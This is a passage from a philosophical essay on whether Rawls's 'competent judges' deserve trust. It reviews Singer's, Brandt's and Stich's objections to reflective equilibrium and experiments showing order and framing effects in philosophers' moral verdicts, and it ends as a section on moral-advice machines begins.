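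Singer started from the passages in which Rawls presents moral theory as an attempt to describe our moral capacity. A description is correct if it fits what it describes. So if people revise their judgments and their theory until the two agree, and the theory then accurately describes their revised capacity, there is no further standard it must meet. Singer concluded that a theory's validity depends on whose judgments people test it against. Two societies with different considered judgments could each have a valid theory, even where the two theories conflicted.

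Schmidt, in *Sidgwick, Reflective Equilibrium and the Triviality Charge*, replies that most defenders of reflective equilibrium use it to test whether people are justified in a belief, not to define truth. Two detectives with different evidence may each have good reason to think that a different suspect acted alone, but at most one of them is right. Likewise, two societies might be justified in accepting conflicting theories even though one of the theories is false.

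Singer's conclusion therefore does not follow from the method alone. But the reply commits Rawls's defenders to more than they may want. If there is a moral truth that a careful society can miss, they need some reason to think that considered judgments tend towards it, just as the detectives have reasons to trust fingerprints.

Weissbord thinks Singer overlooks the original position. People behind the veil of ignorance reason from a nearly constant view of themselves as free and equal, so a society's peculiar opinions should affect their choice less. But the original position is not independent of those opinions, because Rawls adjusts its description to fit some of them. A society that rejected equality would also see no reason to accept the original position.

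The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed another defence, which Weissbord also examines. Dworkin distinguished two ways of understanding the demand that judgments and principles fit together. On the natural model, moral intuitions are like observations of an independent moral reality, while on the constructive model they are more like materials from which a community has to build a consistent programme of action. Under the constructive model, officials who release one prisoner and keep another in a similar case owe both a principle that justifies the difference, whether or not that principle describes any moral fact. Dworkin thought Rawls relied on this model.

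This explains well why public officials should be consistent, but less well why they should build on these particular convictions. Dworkin says that people hold their convictions sincerely. Weissbord answers that sincerity is irrelevant, because the islanders who disinherit widows are also sincere.

O'Neil answers the charge of relativism with the same appeal to consensus. He concedes that if competent people in different societies had no judgments in common, conflicting sets of judgments might be equally valid, but he thinks this is unlikely and that the resulting relativism would be acceptable. He need not concede this for the 1951 procedure, because its stability condition removes both verdicts when competent judges in two societies give opposite verdicts on similar cases. Singer's two valid theories could arise only if someone ran the procedure separately in each society.

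### Where our judgments come from

Singer's other argument concerns where the judgments come from. He asked why we should assume that people's intuitive judgments are a good test of theories. We might equally suppose that they all come from discarded religious systems, warped views of sex and bodily functions, or customs that a group once needed to survive in conditions that disappeared long ago. In that case we would do better to forget our particular judgments and start again.

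Singer gave a clearer illustration in 2005. Christianity dominated Western societies for nearly two thousand years and shaped what people thought about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia. Someone who has given up the religion may still feel certain that helping a dying friend to end her life is wrong. If that certainty survives only because the person's parents and teachers were believers, it is not evidence about euthanasia unless the religious teaching was itself evidence.

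On this argument, learning where a belief came from can remove a person's reason to treat their certainty as evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. A religious tradition might have been right about killing, but for bad reasons. Similarly, a witness's testimony loses its value as evidence once we learn that someone coached the witness, though the testimony may be true.

Mikhail replies that Singer assumes, without argument, that children take their moral judgments from the religion and customs around them. Mikhail takes seriously Rawls's comparison between moral judgment and the capacity for grammar, which suggests that some of the structure of moral judgment might be innate. If it is, people could lose their religion and change their customs without losing the source of many of their judgments. This is a good answer to Singer's 1974 argument, which offered a possibility but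 no evidence of how often it was true. However, the reply does not show that judgments with an innate source are reliable.

The objection also applies more strongly to some judgments than to others. Some of our judgments about sex probably have the history that Singer describes. A discarded religion is a much less plausible explanation of why people disapprove of a neighbour who keeps a borrowed ladder. An investigator could use what historians know to exclude the first kind of judgment and keep the second. Richard Brandt soon pressed a more general version of the objection, asking why anyone's firm conviction should count as evidence at all.

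### Sidgwick's axioms

Singer proposed to start from moral axioms as near as possible to self-evident, meaning that a person who understands them can see that they are true without deriving them from anything else. His model was Sidgwick, who had put forward three such principles. The principle of justice is that if an act is right for one person and wrong for another, there must be some difference between them besides their being two people. The principle of prudence is that a person should not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later merely because it comes sooner. The principle of benevolence is that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe".

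An apparent axiom can be false. As Schmidt reconstructs Singer's reading, Sidgwick would have us check that an axiom is precise, survives reflection, does not conflict with other axioms and is a matter of consensus. An axiom that passes supports the theories that follow from it, and those theories support verdicts on particular cases. Judgments about cases do not support the theories or the axioms.

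Sidgwick spent hundreds of pages comparing utilitarianism with common-sense morality, which is why Rawls saw him as a predecessor. In common-sense morality, people should keep their promises unless keeping one would do great harm. A utilitarian can explain both the rule and the exception by their effects on happiness. Singer reads this comparison as an ad hominem argument, in the old sense of one addressed to what a particular audience already believes. It may persuade someone who trusts common sense that they have a reason to be a utilitarian. On this reading, Sidgwick would have considered utilitarianism just as well supported if it had conflicted with common sense.

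Singer's alternative has an advantage, because a prejudice about a particular group of people is less likely to enter a principle that mentions no group. The history of religion and custom therefore casts less doubt on the axioms than on verdicts about cases. But the axioms still depend on intuition, since Singer offers no proof of the principle of benevolence and someone has to see that it is true. A defender of Rawls can ask why the feeling of obviousness should be more reliable for principles than for cases, when the nobleman may find it obvious that the well born matter more.

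Sidgwick's test of consensus further narrows the difference between him and Rawls. If Sidgwick doubts an axiom because other careful thinkers reject it, he too treats the agreement of competent people as evidence, although he requires thinkers to agree about principles, whereas Rawls required judges to agree about cases. Singer can't consistently rely on agreement among Sidgwick's thinkers while dismissing agreement among Rawls's judges as a fact about people.

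The axioms also leave some practical disagreements unresolved. Two hospitals could both accept that one patient's good matters no more than another's. One might still give the last intensive-care bed to the younger patient, who has more years to gain, while the other might draw lots because each patient has an equal claim. To choose between these policies on Singer's grounds, the hospitals would also have to agree that they should produce the greatest total good, which does not follow from equal importance alone.

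A selector who followed Singer would look for a candidate who reasons well from the right axioms. The selector would first have to know which axioms are right, and Rawls meant his 1951 procedure to avoid that difficulty. The procedure would also discard such a candidate's verdicts, as it discarded the philosophy lecturer's.

### Singer's restatement of 2005

In 1974 Singer could only suggest that our moral judgments had disreputable origins. By 2005 he thought psychology and evolutionary theory had shown that they did, and he used the findings to renew his attack on reflective equilibrium.

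The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had asked people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and come to feel closer. Most people quickly say that it was wrong and then look for reasons. They suggest inbreeding or that the pair might be hurt, then remember that the two used contraception and were not hurt. Many end up saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Singer infers that the reasons never produced the judgment, since people keep it after their reasons fail. Haidt had also collected evidence from several other areas that people typically make moral judgments quickly and that reasoning tends to come afterwards.

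Singer's other main evidence came from Joshua Greene and colleagues at Princeton, who scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it is diverted onto a track where it will kill one, and most people would divert it. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say this is wrong. Philosophers had spent decades looking for a principle to justify the difference. One candidate, that it is wrong to use a person as a means, would rule out pushing the stranger, but it would also rule out diverting the trolley onto a loop of track where the stranger's body would stop it, which most people would do.

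Greene looked for a cause instead of a justification. He predicted that dilemmas about harming someone directly and personally would produce more activity in parts of the brain associated with emotion, and that the minority who approved of pushing would take longer to answer because they had to overcome an emotional response. Both predictions held, and the people who approved also showed more activity in areas associated with cognition. Singer himself called these results preliminary.

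Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history people could be violent only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they evolved strong reactions to such acts. Nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until a century or two ago. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether someone was killed in a way that was possible a million years ago. On this view philosophers should stop looking for a principle that separates the two cases. He made a similar argument in a short article of the same year, *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), drawing on research into the mental shortcuts people use in moral judgment.

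The restatement avoids Mikhail's reply because Singer no longer needs to assume that children learn their moral judgments from their culture. He now says that many of these judgments have an innate source and should not be trusted for that reason. He adds that moral ideas shared by all peoples might reflect only a common evolutionary inheritance. This is more worrying for Rawls than the earlier argument, because agreement across cultures had seemed to be the best protection against the influence of any one culture.

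But the science alone does not establish Singer's conclusion. He admits that Greene's data cannot prove a moral view right or wrong without a further argument. His further argument is that closeness makes no moral difference, which he accepts because he finds it obvious. Evolution also gave people the ability to count and to see when someone is in pain, and nobody distrusts those abilities just because they evolved. To tell which evolved responses mislead us, we need some moral judgments that we already trust.

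Singer accepts that his own view may rest on an intuition, such as that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He calls it a "rational intuition", like Sidgwick's axioms, and argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced it because natural selection gives people little concern for strangers as such. If he is right, the intuition can't be dismissed as a product of evolution, but that doesn't give us a reason to believe it. Nor do the longer response times, since people can think slowly and still reach a wrong answer.

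One could also accept the intuition that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to push the stranger. The intuition compares two outcomes, and people who refuse usually agree with it but deny that it entitles anyone to kill. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, argues against Singer that it is hard to argue at all without some trust in received opinion, and Singer's own argument seems to support this.

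Norman Daniels had developed wide reflective equilibrium, in which people also take account of background theories, and these could include a theory of how moral intuitions evolved. Singer conceded that he had no objection to a version wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he complained that such a method is "close to vacuous" because it allows any way of doing ethics, including Sidgwick's.

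Schmidt answers that the wide method still excludes philosophers who claim to have found unquestionable moral truths, as Descartes seems to have claimed about knowledge, because it treats every belief as open to revision. This shows that the method is not empty, but it gives little help to someone choosing a judge. They would learn that a good candidate keeps an open mind, but not which of the candidate's verdicts to trust.

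### Which objections reach the 1951 procedure

Hare and Singer wrote about Rawls's 1971 book, *A Theory of Justice*, but Singer says in a 2005 note that reflective equilibrium already appears in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where Rawls made the analogy with science explicit. Singer thinks the analogy is misconceived. A scientific theory explains observations of the world, and scientists may not discard an observation without explaining what went wrong with it. In his view, a moral theory does not have to explain our judgments, and it might reject all of them and still be the best theory.

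This criticism is partly fair, because in 1951 Rawls let judges abandon a verdict without finding out what had misled them. But he compared ethics mainly with inductive logic, whose principles also guide people's beliefs rather than explain them, so Singer's contrast between explaining and guiding does not count against that comparison.

The other objections reach the two works to different extents.

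| Objection | Against the 1971 book | Against the 1951 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The author and like-minded readers merely agree with each other | Succeeds, since one person's judgments are enough to begin with | Fails, since many judges at different times and places must agree |
| Rawls tailors the theory to his own intuitions | Succeeds in part, since he also revises judgments | Fails against the procedure, though his own examples did not follow it |
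| Each society could have its own valid theory | Succeeds only if fitting people's judgments makes a theory true | Fails, since the procedure supports no principle where competent judges divide |
| Facts about what people think cannot justify principles | Succeeds unless there is a reason to trust those people | Weaker, since the marks and conditions offer such a reason |
| The judgments may share a distorting cause | Succeeds in part, since people can reject a judgment after learning its cause | Succeeds where the marks and conditions cannot detect the cause |

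Rawls's 1951 conditions would exclude the siblings' story as well as the trolley dilemmas, because the story is hypothetical and contains no conflict of interests for a judge to settle. Haidt's subjects also answered quickly, without the careful inquiry that Rawls required. The experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about considered judgments in the 1951 sense, although many of these verdicts count as considered judgments under Rawls's looser 1971 definition.

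However, the conditions do not exclude verdicts that come from a tendency all the judges share. In the example of the twelve food stores, the judges hear people who come to the counter. Suppose hungrier families live in a valley with no store, and a clerk asks whether to send them a parcel or give it to the person waiting. If human beings respond more strongly to someone in front of them, all twelve judges may favour the person at the counter. They have nothing to gain, they feel sure, they used no principle, and judges elsewhere would agree with them. Their verdict would therefore count as a considered judgment, and the stability condition would make it look more trustworthy.

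Rawls's fourth test may not expose the mistake, because the same tendency may have shaped the judges' other verdicts. An investigator could do better by having some judges meet the claimants and others read written statements of the same claims. If the two groups decided differently, nearness would have affected the verdicts. The investigator would still have to decide whether it should, since some people think we owe more to those in front of us.

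## Whether selected judges deserve trust: arguments and experiments since 1979

Singer distrusted many moral judgments because of where he thought they came from. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt argued that a critic did not have to explain what was wrong with such judgments, because nobody had given a positive reason to trust them. This credibility objection applies to any method that builds principles out of people's convictions. If Brandt was right, Rawls's competent judges could be careful, impartial and unanimous without giving anyone a reason to believe them.

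### The credibility objection

Brandt distinguished how strongly people believe something from how much it deserves belief. Suppose the tenants of a house feel sure of a dozen things about its ghost, such as that it walks on Fridays. They drop two that conflict with the rest and find a few principles that fit the others. Their beliefs are now more coherent but no more credible, because the beliefs they started with weren't credible. Brandt thought moral convictions might be in the same position. He asked Rawls's supporters, in a question Weissbord quotes, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also quotes his objection that nobody had offered a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility.

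Suppose twelve judges decide independently between two answers, and each has the same chance, *p*, of being right. Ten choose one answer and two choose the other. If nothing else favours either answer, the odds that the ten are right are (*p* / (1 − *p*))⁸, where 8 is the size of the majority's lead. If *p* is 0.6, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the ten are right. If *p* is 0.5, the odds are even, so the agreement is not evidence for either answer. If *p* is 0.4, the odds are about 26 to 1 that the ten are wrong. Agreement can turn each judge's small advantage over chance into strong evidence, but only if the judges have that advantage. Rawls therefore needed only judges who do somewhat better than chance and whose mistakes are independent, and Brandt's complaint is that nobody had shown even this.

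Brandt also distrusted people's moral beliefs because he thought they depend largely on the tradition people grow up in. He wanted people to step outside their tradition and separate what is still justifiable from what is left over from a once useful morality. He thought reflective equilibrium might only reshuffle their prejudices. His own method was to ask which moral code fully rational people would support, and he did not think it a serious defect that they might support different ones. That may be a reasonable view of morality, but it would not help two hospitals with opposite beliefs about age, since each might find that its own policy passed his test.

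### Daniels's reply

Norman Daniels answered in the same year, in "Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics". On his account, a person tries to make their considered judgments, moral principles and background theories fit together. The background theories cover matters such as what a person is, how societies work and what morality is for. Any of these beliefs can be revised. Daniels said that people could in principle give up even the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously, although they would probably first have to imagine persons quite unlike the ones we know.

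Daniels required the background theories to support the principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principles already fit. Suppose a theorist at the food stores defends the principle of need by saying that people are above all creatures with needs. If the theorist believes this only because it seems right to feed the hungriest first, the theory adds no support, because it rests on a judgment the principle already fits. The theory gives the principle some further support if it also explains why people fall ill or how children develop.

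Daniels also thought that Brandt relied on a misleading comparison between moral judgments and observations. When a lookout reports a ship, scientists can explain why such reports are usually correct by describing light, the eye and the brain. Nobody can give a similar explanation for moral judgments, so they look suspect. But scientists developed their explanation of vision by trusting many observations before they could explain why observations are reliable. Moral theory is at a much earlier stage, so Daniels thought it premature to demand such an explanation now. He added that a considered moral judgment resembles a theoretical claim more than a report of what someone saw.

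This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a belief is worthless until someone has explained its reliability. It is a weaker answer to Brandt, because people could check observations before they could explain why observation was reliable. A captain who knew no optics could test a lookout's reliability by sailing closer to see if the ship was there, but there is no comparable way to test a moral judge.

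Weissbord instead asks why anyone should rely on the background theories. If people accept them because they fit considered judgments, Brandt can repeat his objection about those judgments. If people accept them because they lead to acceptable principles, the whole system is merely coherent. Daniels suggested that people may agree on many moral judgments because some of their shared background theories are roughly true, but Weissbord replies that this needs separate evidence. The problem is more serious for a theory about the purpose of morality than for one in psychology or economics, because researchers can test psychological and economic theories without asking anyone for a moral opinion.

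Other critics doubt that the method would remove even terrible starting points. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include a duty to kill at random now and then. In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight (2017) answers that wide reflection would very probably remove such a judgment, and that science can't guarantee better. Knight's example is a researcher who believes that religion requires ignoring evidence about the origin of fruit flies. This researcher could follow every laboratory procedure and still hold unreasonable views about that origin. The comparison is fair, but scientists would not appoint that researcher to settle a dispute about fruit flies. Rawls's 1951 procedure deals with the supposed duty to kill more simply, because other competent judges would not give the same verdict.

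Daniels's reply is most useful to people revising their own beliefs. They have nothing else to start from, so it makes sense for them to trust a conviction until something counts against it. The hospital staff do not have to start from a candidate's convictions and can decline to appoint the candidate. T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's leading defenders, concedes the point in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He says that one can accept that a person is well informed and has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without concluding that the person is justified in accepting the resulting principles.

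The staff can still take one useful idea from Daniels, that their background theories can include a theory of what makes people judge well or badly. Rawls's marks and conditions are a rough theory of this kind. Brandt's objection then becomes partly a question for psychologists, who can test whether intelligent, informed and reflective people are less subject to influences that should not affect a moral verdict.

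### Stich and Nisbett's appeal to experts

Psychologists had already begun to ask this about reasoning in general. Goodman had held that a rule of inference needs no justification beyond its fit with the inferences people accept on reflection. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980), the philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett argued that he had assumed too much about how people reason. Their examples included the gambler's fallacy, such as the belief that a roulette number becomes more likely to come up the longer it fails to appear. They argued that many people reason this way and would accept the rule if someone stated it to them. Henry Coppée endorsed the rule in the 1874 edition of his logic textbook.

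Another of their examples resembles the untested remedy in Rawls's model of inductive logic. Experimenters told people that 581 treated patients recovered and 83 did not, while 287 untreated patients recovered and 41 did not. The recovery rate is 87.5% in both groups, so the figures are no evidence that the treatment works. Many people concluded that it does, and some defended this conclusion by pointing out how many treated patients had recovered. By Goodman's standard, the rule these people used would be justified for them.

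A follower of Goodman might reply that these people would give up the fallacy if someone explained it. Stich and Nisbett agreed that people often do. But Stich and Nisbett had also led a few people who correctly rejected the gambler's fallacy to doubt themselves, by arguing that a fair coin which lands heads many times must later produce extra tails to even things out. They stopped, for moral reasons, before converting anyone. This raises a problem for Rawls's second test, in which judges freely discuss a principle and come to accept it, because a plausible argument from a respected speaker can spread mistakes as well as correct them.

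Stich and Nisbett's first remedy was to defer to experts. A gambler who wants to know whether his rule is justified can consult his "cognitive betters", the people his society recognises as authorities on that kind of inference. On this account, a rule is justified if it fits the experts' reflective practice, whatever the gambler accepts. Stich and Nisbett compared this with the way educated people defer to doctors about leukaemia and to mathematicians about proofs.

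Stich and Nisbett then rejected this account as it stood. If "justified" meant "accepted by the recognised experts", anyone who claimed that the experts had rejected a justified rule would be contradicting themselves. Yet people do claim this, and occasionally they are right. In Stich and Nisbett's final version, a speaker who calls a rule justified means that it fits the reflective practice of whichever group the speaker thinks appropriate. Most people have the recognised authorities in mind, though a rebel may mean only himself. Stich and Nisbett thought that a dispute between speakers who choose different groups resembles a political one, and that social power, personal style and historical accident may settle it.

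That would be a problem for the two hospitals, since each could name its own experts and call its own policy justified. Conee and Feldman (1983) replied in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules* that the new account is open to much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. Stich himself later rejected the appeal to experts, arguing in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity* (1988) that neither way of picking the experts works. Defining them as the people whose inferences really are justified begs the question. If they are picked in another way, the whole group might endorse an absurd rule under the influence of ideology or drugs.

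Rawls picked his judges in the second way, so Stich's argument applies to him, but it damages his position less than Goodman's. Stich attacked the claim that being justified simply *is* passing a test of reflective equilibrium, and set aside the more modest claim that passing the test is good evidence of being justified. A single possible case in which the experts go wrong refutes the first claim but not the second, just as a possible epidemic of mistaken diagnoses doesn't show that nobody should consult doctors. Rawls made the modest kind of claim in 1951. He said that competent judges are the people most likely to decide correctly, and allowed that they make mistakes.

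The modest claim still needs evidence, and experts on probability have plenty of it. They can use a casino's records to show a gambler that his number comes up no more often after a long absence. Experts on morality can't produce such records, but researchers can at least look for signs that these experts' judgment is unreliable.

### Order and wording

One such sign is a verdict that changes with something irrelevant. By the 2000s, experimental philosophers, who study intuitive judgments with surveys and experiments, had found that ordinary people's verdicts on imaginary cases depend partly on the order in which they read the cases. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, call the most popular response the "expertise defence". Its supporters say that these results concern untrained people and that professional philosophers judge such cases better.

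To test this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012) gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some pairs were versions of the trolley problem. Others contrasted a drunk driver who kills someone with one who gets home safely, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

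In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for circumstances that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One case always involved diverting the trolley with a switch. The other involved either pushing a person into the trolley's path or dropping a person there through a trapdoor.

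Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. The safe programme saves 200, while the risky one has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die instead. The figures below for this choice are from the first disaster each participant considered.

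| Answer | Under one presentation | Under the other |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching are equally good or bad (all participants) | 24% (switch first) | 45% (push first) |
| Dropping and switching are equally good or bad (all participants) | 46% (switch first) | 70% (drop first) |
| The two trolley cases are equal (professors specialising in ethics) | 26% (switch first) | 56% (switch second) |
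| The two trolley cases are equal (other philosophers) | 42% (switch first) | 52% (switch second) |
| Prefer the risky programme (philosophers) | 32% ("saved") | 79% ("die") |
| Prefer the risky programme (other academics) | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |

The order of the cases mainly affected ratings of the switch case. People who read it first rated it 3.2 on average, slightly on the good side, and people who had just read about pushing or dropping someone rated it 4.2, a difference of about six-tenths of a standard deviation. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. It seems that people who have just condemned pushing feel some pressure to condemn switching too, but those who have just accepted switching still feel free to condemn pushing.

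Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to reflect, making them wait at least 15 seconds after each case and telling them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing it. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had held a stable opinion about it beforehand were no less affected. The ethics professors shifted more than other philosophers, though this difference may be due to chance. One analysis weakly suggested that philosophers were less affected by order than other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman said their main result surprised them, and they were still inclined to think that the effects must fade at some level of expertise.

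These figures allow an estimate of how often people were wrong. Whether pushing and switching are morally equal does not depend on which one a person reads about first, so anyone who would call them equal in one order and unequal in the other is wrong in one of the two cases. Participants were randomly assigned an order, so the gap between 24% and 45% suggests that at least 21% of people would change their answer. At least 10% of answers across the two orders were then wrong, whichever answer is right. The true figure could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out when researchers compare two groups. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that accurate estimates require testing the same people under both presentations.

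The same calculation for the disaster gives a minimum of about 23% for philosophers, assuming that one programme is right however it is described. The psychologist David Mandel has questioned this assumption. He suggests that, when 600 lives are at stake, people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make it sensible to prefer a different programme under each description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then have had the same effect in the second disaster each person considered, but preferences moved closer to an even split.

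Judges with error rates of 10% or 23% can still do much better than chance, which is all that Rawls needed. The experiments cast more doubt on whether judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose an investigator counts a verdict as stable when ten judges in twelve agree, as in the example of the food stores. Of twelve typical academics from this study, about ten will prefer the risky programme if they read about deaths, and the investigator will record a stable verdict. Only about five will prefer it if they read about lives saved, so there will be no stable verdict. Judges who read the same wording lean the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the formula for independent judges implies.

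### Whose action it is

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether moral judgments are also influenced by whether a case is about "you" or somebody else. They used a well-known story in which a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to release nineteen if a visiting botanist will shoot one. Half the participants read that they were the visitor, and the rest that the visitor was a man called Jim. The researchers questioned 40 undergraduates at Rutgers University and 62 professional philosophers at a conference.

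Among the undergraduates, 19% said that they themselves would be obliged to shoot, but 53% said that Jim would be. The philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying it of themselves and 9% of Jim. In a second experiment, 49 philosophers judged whether a bystander may divert a trolley. They were more permissive towards themselves (89%) than towards a stranger called John (64%). In an earlier study by other researchers, undergraduates had been less permissive towards themselves (65%) than towards John (90%).

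These groups were small, so a few different answers would have changed the percentages considerably, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a later study that replicated the result. That study also found that the smell of cleaning fluid influenced philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's, though in the opposite direction.

Conscientious people often demand more of themselves than of others. That could explain, without any bias, why philosophers felt more obliged to shoot than they thought Jim was, but not why they thought the switch more permissible for themselves than for John. Tobia and colleagues consider whether philosophers might believe that they have better motives than the men in the stories. They reply that a defender of this view would have to show both that philosophers believe it and that it is true. They also accept that their sample included philosophers of every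 kind, so the results provide little evidence about specialists in ethics.

This experiment bears more directly on sympathetic knowledge than the findings about the order of trolley cases do. A competent judge has to appraise other people's interests as carefully as their own, and someone who does this well would presumably reach the same verdict whoever holds the gun. On average, neither group did.

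Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, used a validated test to identify people with expert knowledge of the free will debate. Extraversion, a partly inherited personality trait, still influenced these experts' judgments about freedom and responsibility. Rawls's procedure copes better with this kind of influence than with the others, because a large group of judges will include both outgoing and reserved people, whose leanings should partly cancel out.

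The most favourable evidence for experts comes from Horvath and Wiegmann, who compared ethicists with laypeople on five well-known biases. The ethicists did slightly better in some cases, but some of the biases affected them too. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was not enough to support the expertise defence as philosophers usually present it.

### Asking the same person twice

Rawls also wanted verdicts that hold from one day to the next. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, tested whether people's moral judgments are this stable. They asked people to judge the same acts in three sessions, six to eight days apart, using sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can harm one person to save several. Some people accepted a judgment in one session but not in another.

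In a blog post, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), the two researchers reported no evidence that the instability arose because philosophers had designed the dilemmas to be difficult. Judgments about the dilemmas did not stand out as less stable than answers to other questionnaires that ask for moral judgments. The researchers also found no evidence for two other explanations.

An earlier study, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), also compared dilemmas with two moral questionnaires and found them similar on three measures of stability. More importantly for Rawls, it found that when people changed their judgments, the changes were hard to explain as changes of mind based on reasons. A reasonable judge will reconsider a verdict on learning something new, such as that a late employee looks after a sick parent. But if a judge reverses a verdict a week later with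 no new information or argument, the reversal shows only that one of the two verdicts was wrong.

A person's answers can also depend on how a researcher asks for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in all. They found that people can rank one action as morally better than another when asked one way, then reverse that ranking when asked in a way that should be equivalent. Consumers do something similar when they put a higher price on one product but choose the other.

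These findings show that a single interview is a poor way to learn what somebody thinks. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* observes that procedures that collect people's moral preferences to constrain an AI system's goals nearly always survey each person only once.

### How far the experiments test the 1951 procedure

Rawls would have discarded nearly all the verdicts in these studies before looking at them. The table compares the conditions he set in 1951 with what the experimenters did.

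| Condition in 1951 | In the experiments |
|---|---|
| Immunity from consequences | Satisfied, since nothing happened to participants whatever they answered |
| Nothing to gain | Satisfied |
| Actual, familiar conflict | Not satisfied, since the cases were mostly invented emergencies |
| Inquiry and a fair hearing | Not satisfied, since participants read a short text and could ask nobody about it |
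| Certitude | Mostly unknown, though some philosophers reported a stable opinion |
| Stability | Doubtful wherever order, wording or a week's delay changed the answers |
| Intuitive judgment | Doubtful for philosophers who know the theories |

The missing hearing may matter most. In a real dispute over a rescue plan, one side would talk about the people it saves and the other about the people it leaves to die. The judge would hear both descriptions, which might remove much of the effect of wording. The 2015 study gives some idea of how much would remain. Participants judging its second disaster had already seen a similar problem in the opposite wording, and their preferences were closer to an even split. If real judges responded in the same way, a fair hearing would remove an agreement produced by the wording and leave the judges divided, so their verdict would fail the stability condition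 and be discarded. The procedure would have worked, but the investigator would have less evidence.

Rawls's last condition excludes philosophers who decide by applying a theory, as it excluded the lecturer in the quarrel about trumpet practice. Many of those in the 2015 study could have done so, since 77% knew both the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that harming someone as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. Anyone who applied it consistently would call pushing worse than switching, whichever case came first. The large shifts suggest that many philosophers were not applying it consistently.

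Some philosophers may even have chosen a principle to suit the verdicts they had just given. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first, and 46% after reading the push case first. This difference did not reappear in 2015, when the figures were 59% and 62%, but the later study did find a related effect. Of the philosophers who had judged the pushing case, 22% said that it is better to harm someone face to face than at a distance, compared with 32% of those who had judged the trapdoor case. If verdicts shape principles in this way, a judge who accepts a principle after giving a set of verdicts provides less independent support for it than Rawls supposed in his second test.

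The experiments also did not compare people who have Rawls's marks of a competent judge with people who lack them. The academics in the comparison group had advanced degrees, and most probably had as much intelligence and general knowledge as the philosophers. The studies mainly show that philosophical training adds little protection, and Rawls never required such training. He might have welcomed the result, since he thought that ordinary people can judge as well as specialists.

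Even so, the results count against assuming that people with Rawls's marks of competence, such as intelligence and open-mindedness, will be free of bias. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on simple mathematics problems with tempting wrong answers, and that graduate students in philosophy are better than other groups at evaluating arguments. These abilities are close to the ones Rawls wanted, yet order and wording still influenced philosophers' moral verdicts. Intelligence analysts, whose work requires careful judgment of evidence, were more influenced by wording than college students were in a study of the disease problem. The marks may still make people better judges in other ways, for example by making them less likely to overlook a relevant fact, but none of these experiments measured that.

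One of Rawls's tests of reasonableness, that judges know their own leanings and allow for them, looks particularly hard to pass. In the 2015 study, 62% of philosophers said they were familiar with the effect of wording on choices between risks, and some considered themselves experts on it. The effect was no smaller among them. A judge can sincerely try to allow for a known bias and still fail, so a selector who relies on candidates' accounts of their own prejudices will learn less than Rawls hoped.

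The experiments do give selectors a method that Rawls lacked. The hospital staff could describe the same dispute over a bed to a candidate twice, some weeks apart, changing the order of the patients and the wording of the risks. They could notice that the candidate had changed sides for no reason without agreeing on who should get the bed. They would still have to agree on which differences are irrelevant, and sometimes they won't, for example if one of them thinks that a doctor owes more to a patient already on the ward. A candidate who passed could also be consistently wrong, as the nobleman might be, but repeated failures would give both hospitals a reason to look for someone else.

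## Early machines built on judges' verdicts, 2006–2022

Rawls never collected the verdicts his 1951 procedure called for. Computer scientists began collecting moral verdicts in the 2000s because programs meant to give moral advice needed examples to work from. One group derived a rule from a few specialists' verdicts, and another trained a neural network on 1.7 million judgments from online workers. Both groups cited the *Outline* but neither followed it closely.

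### A rule from four verdicts

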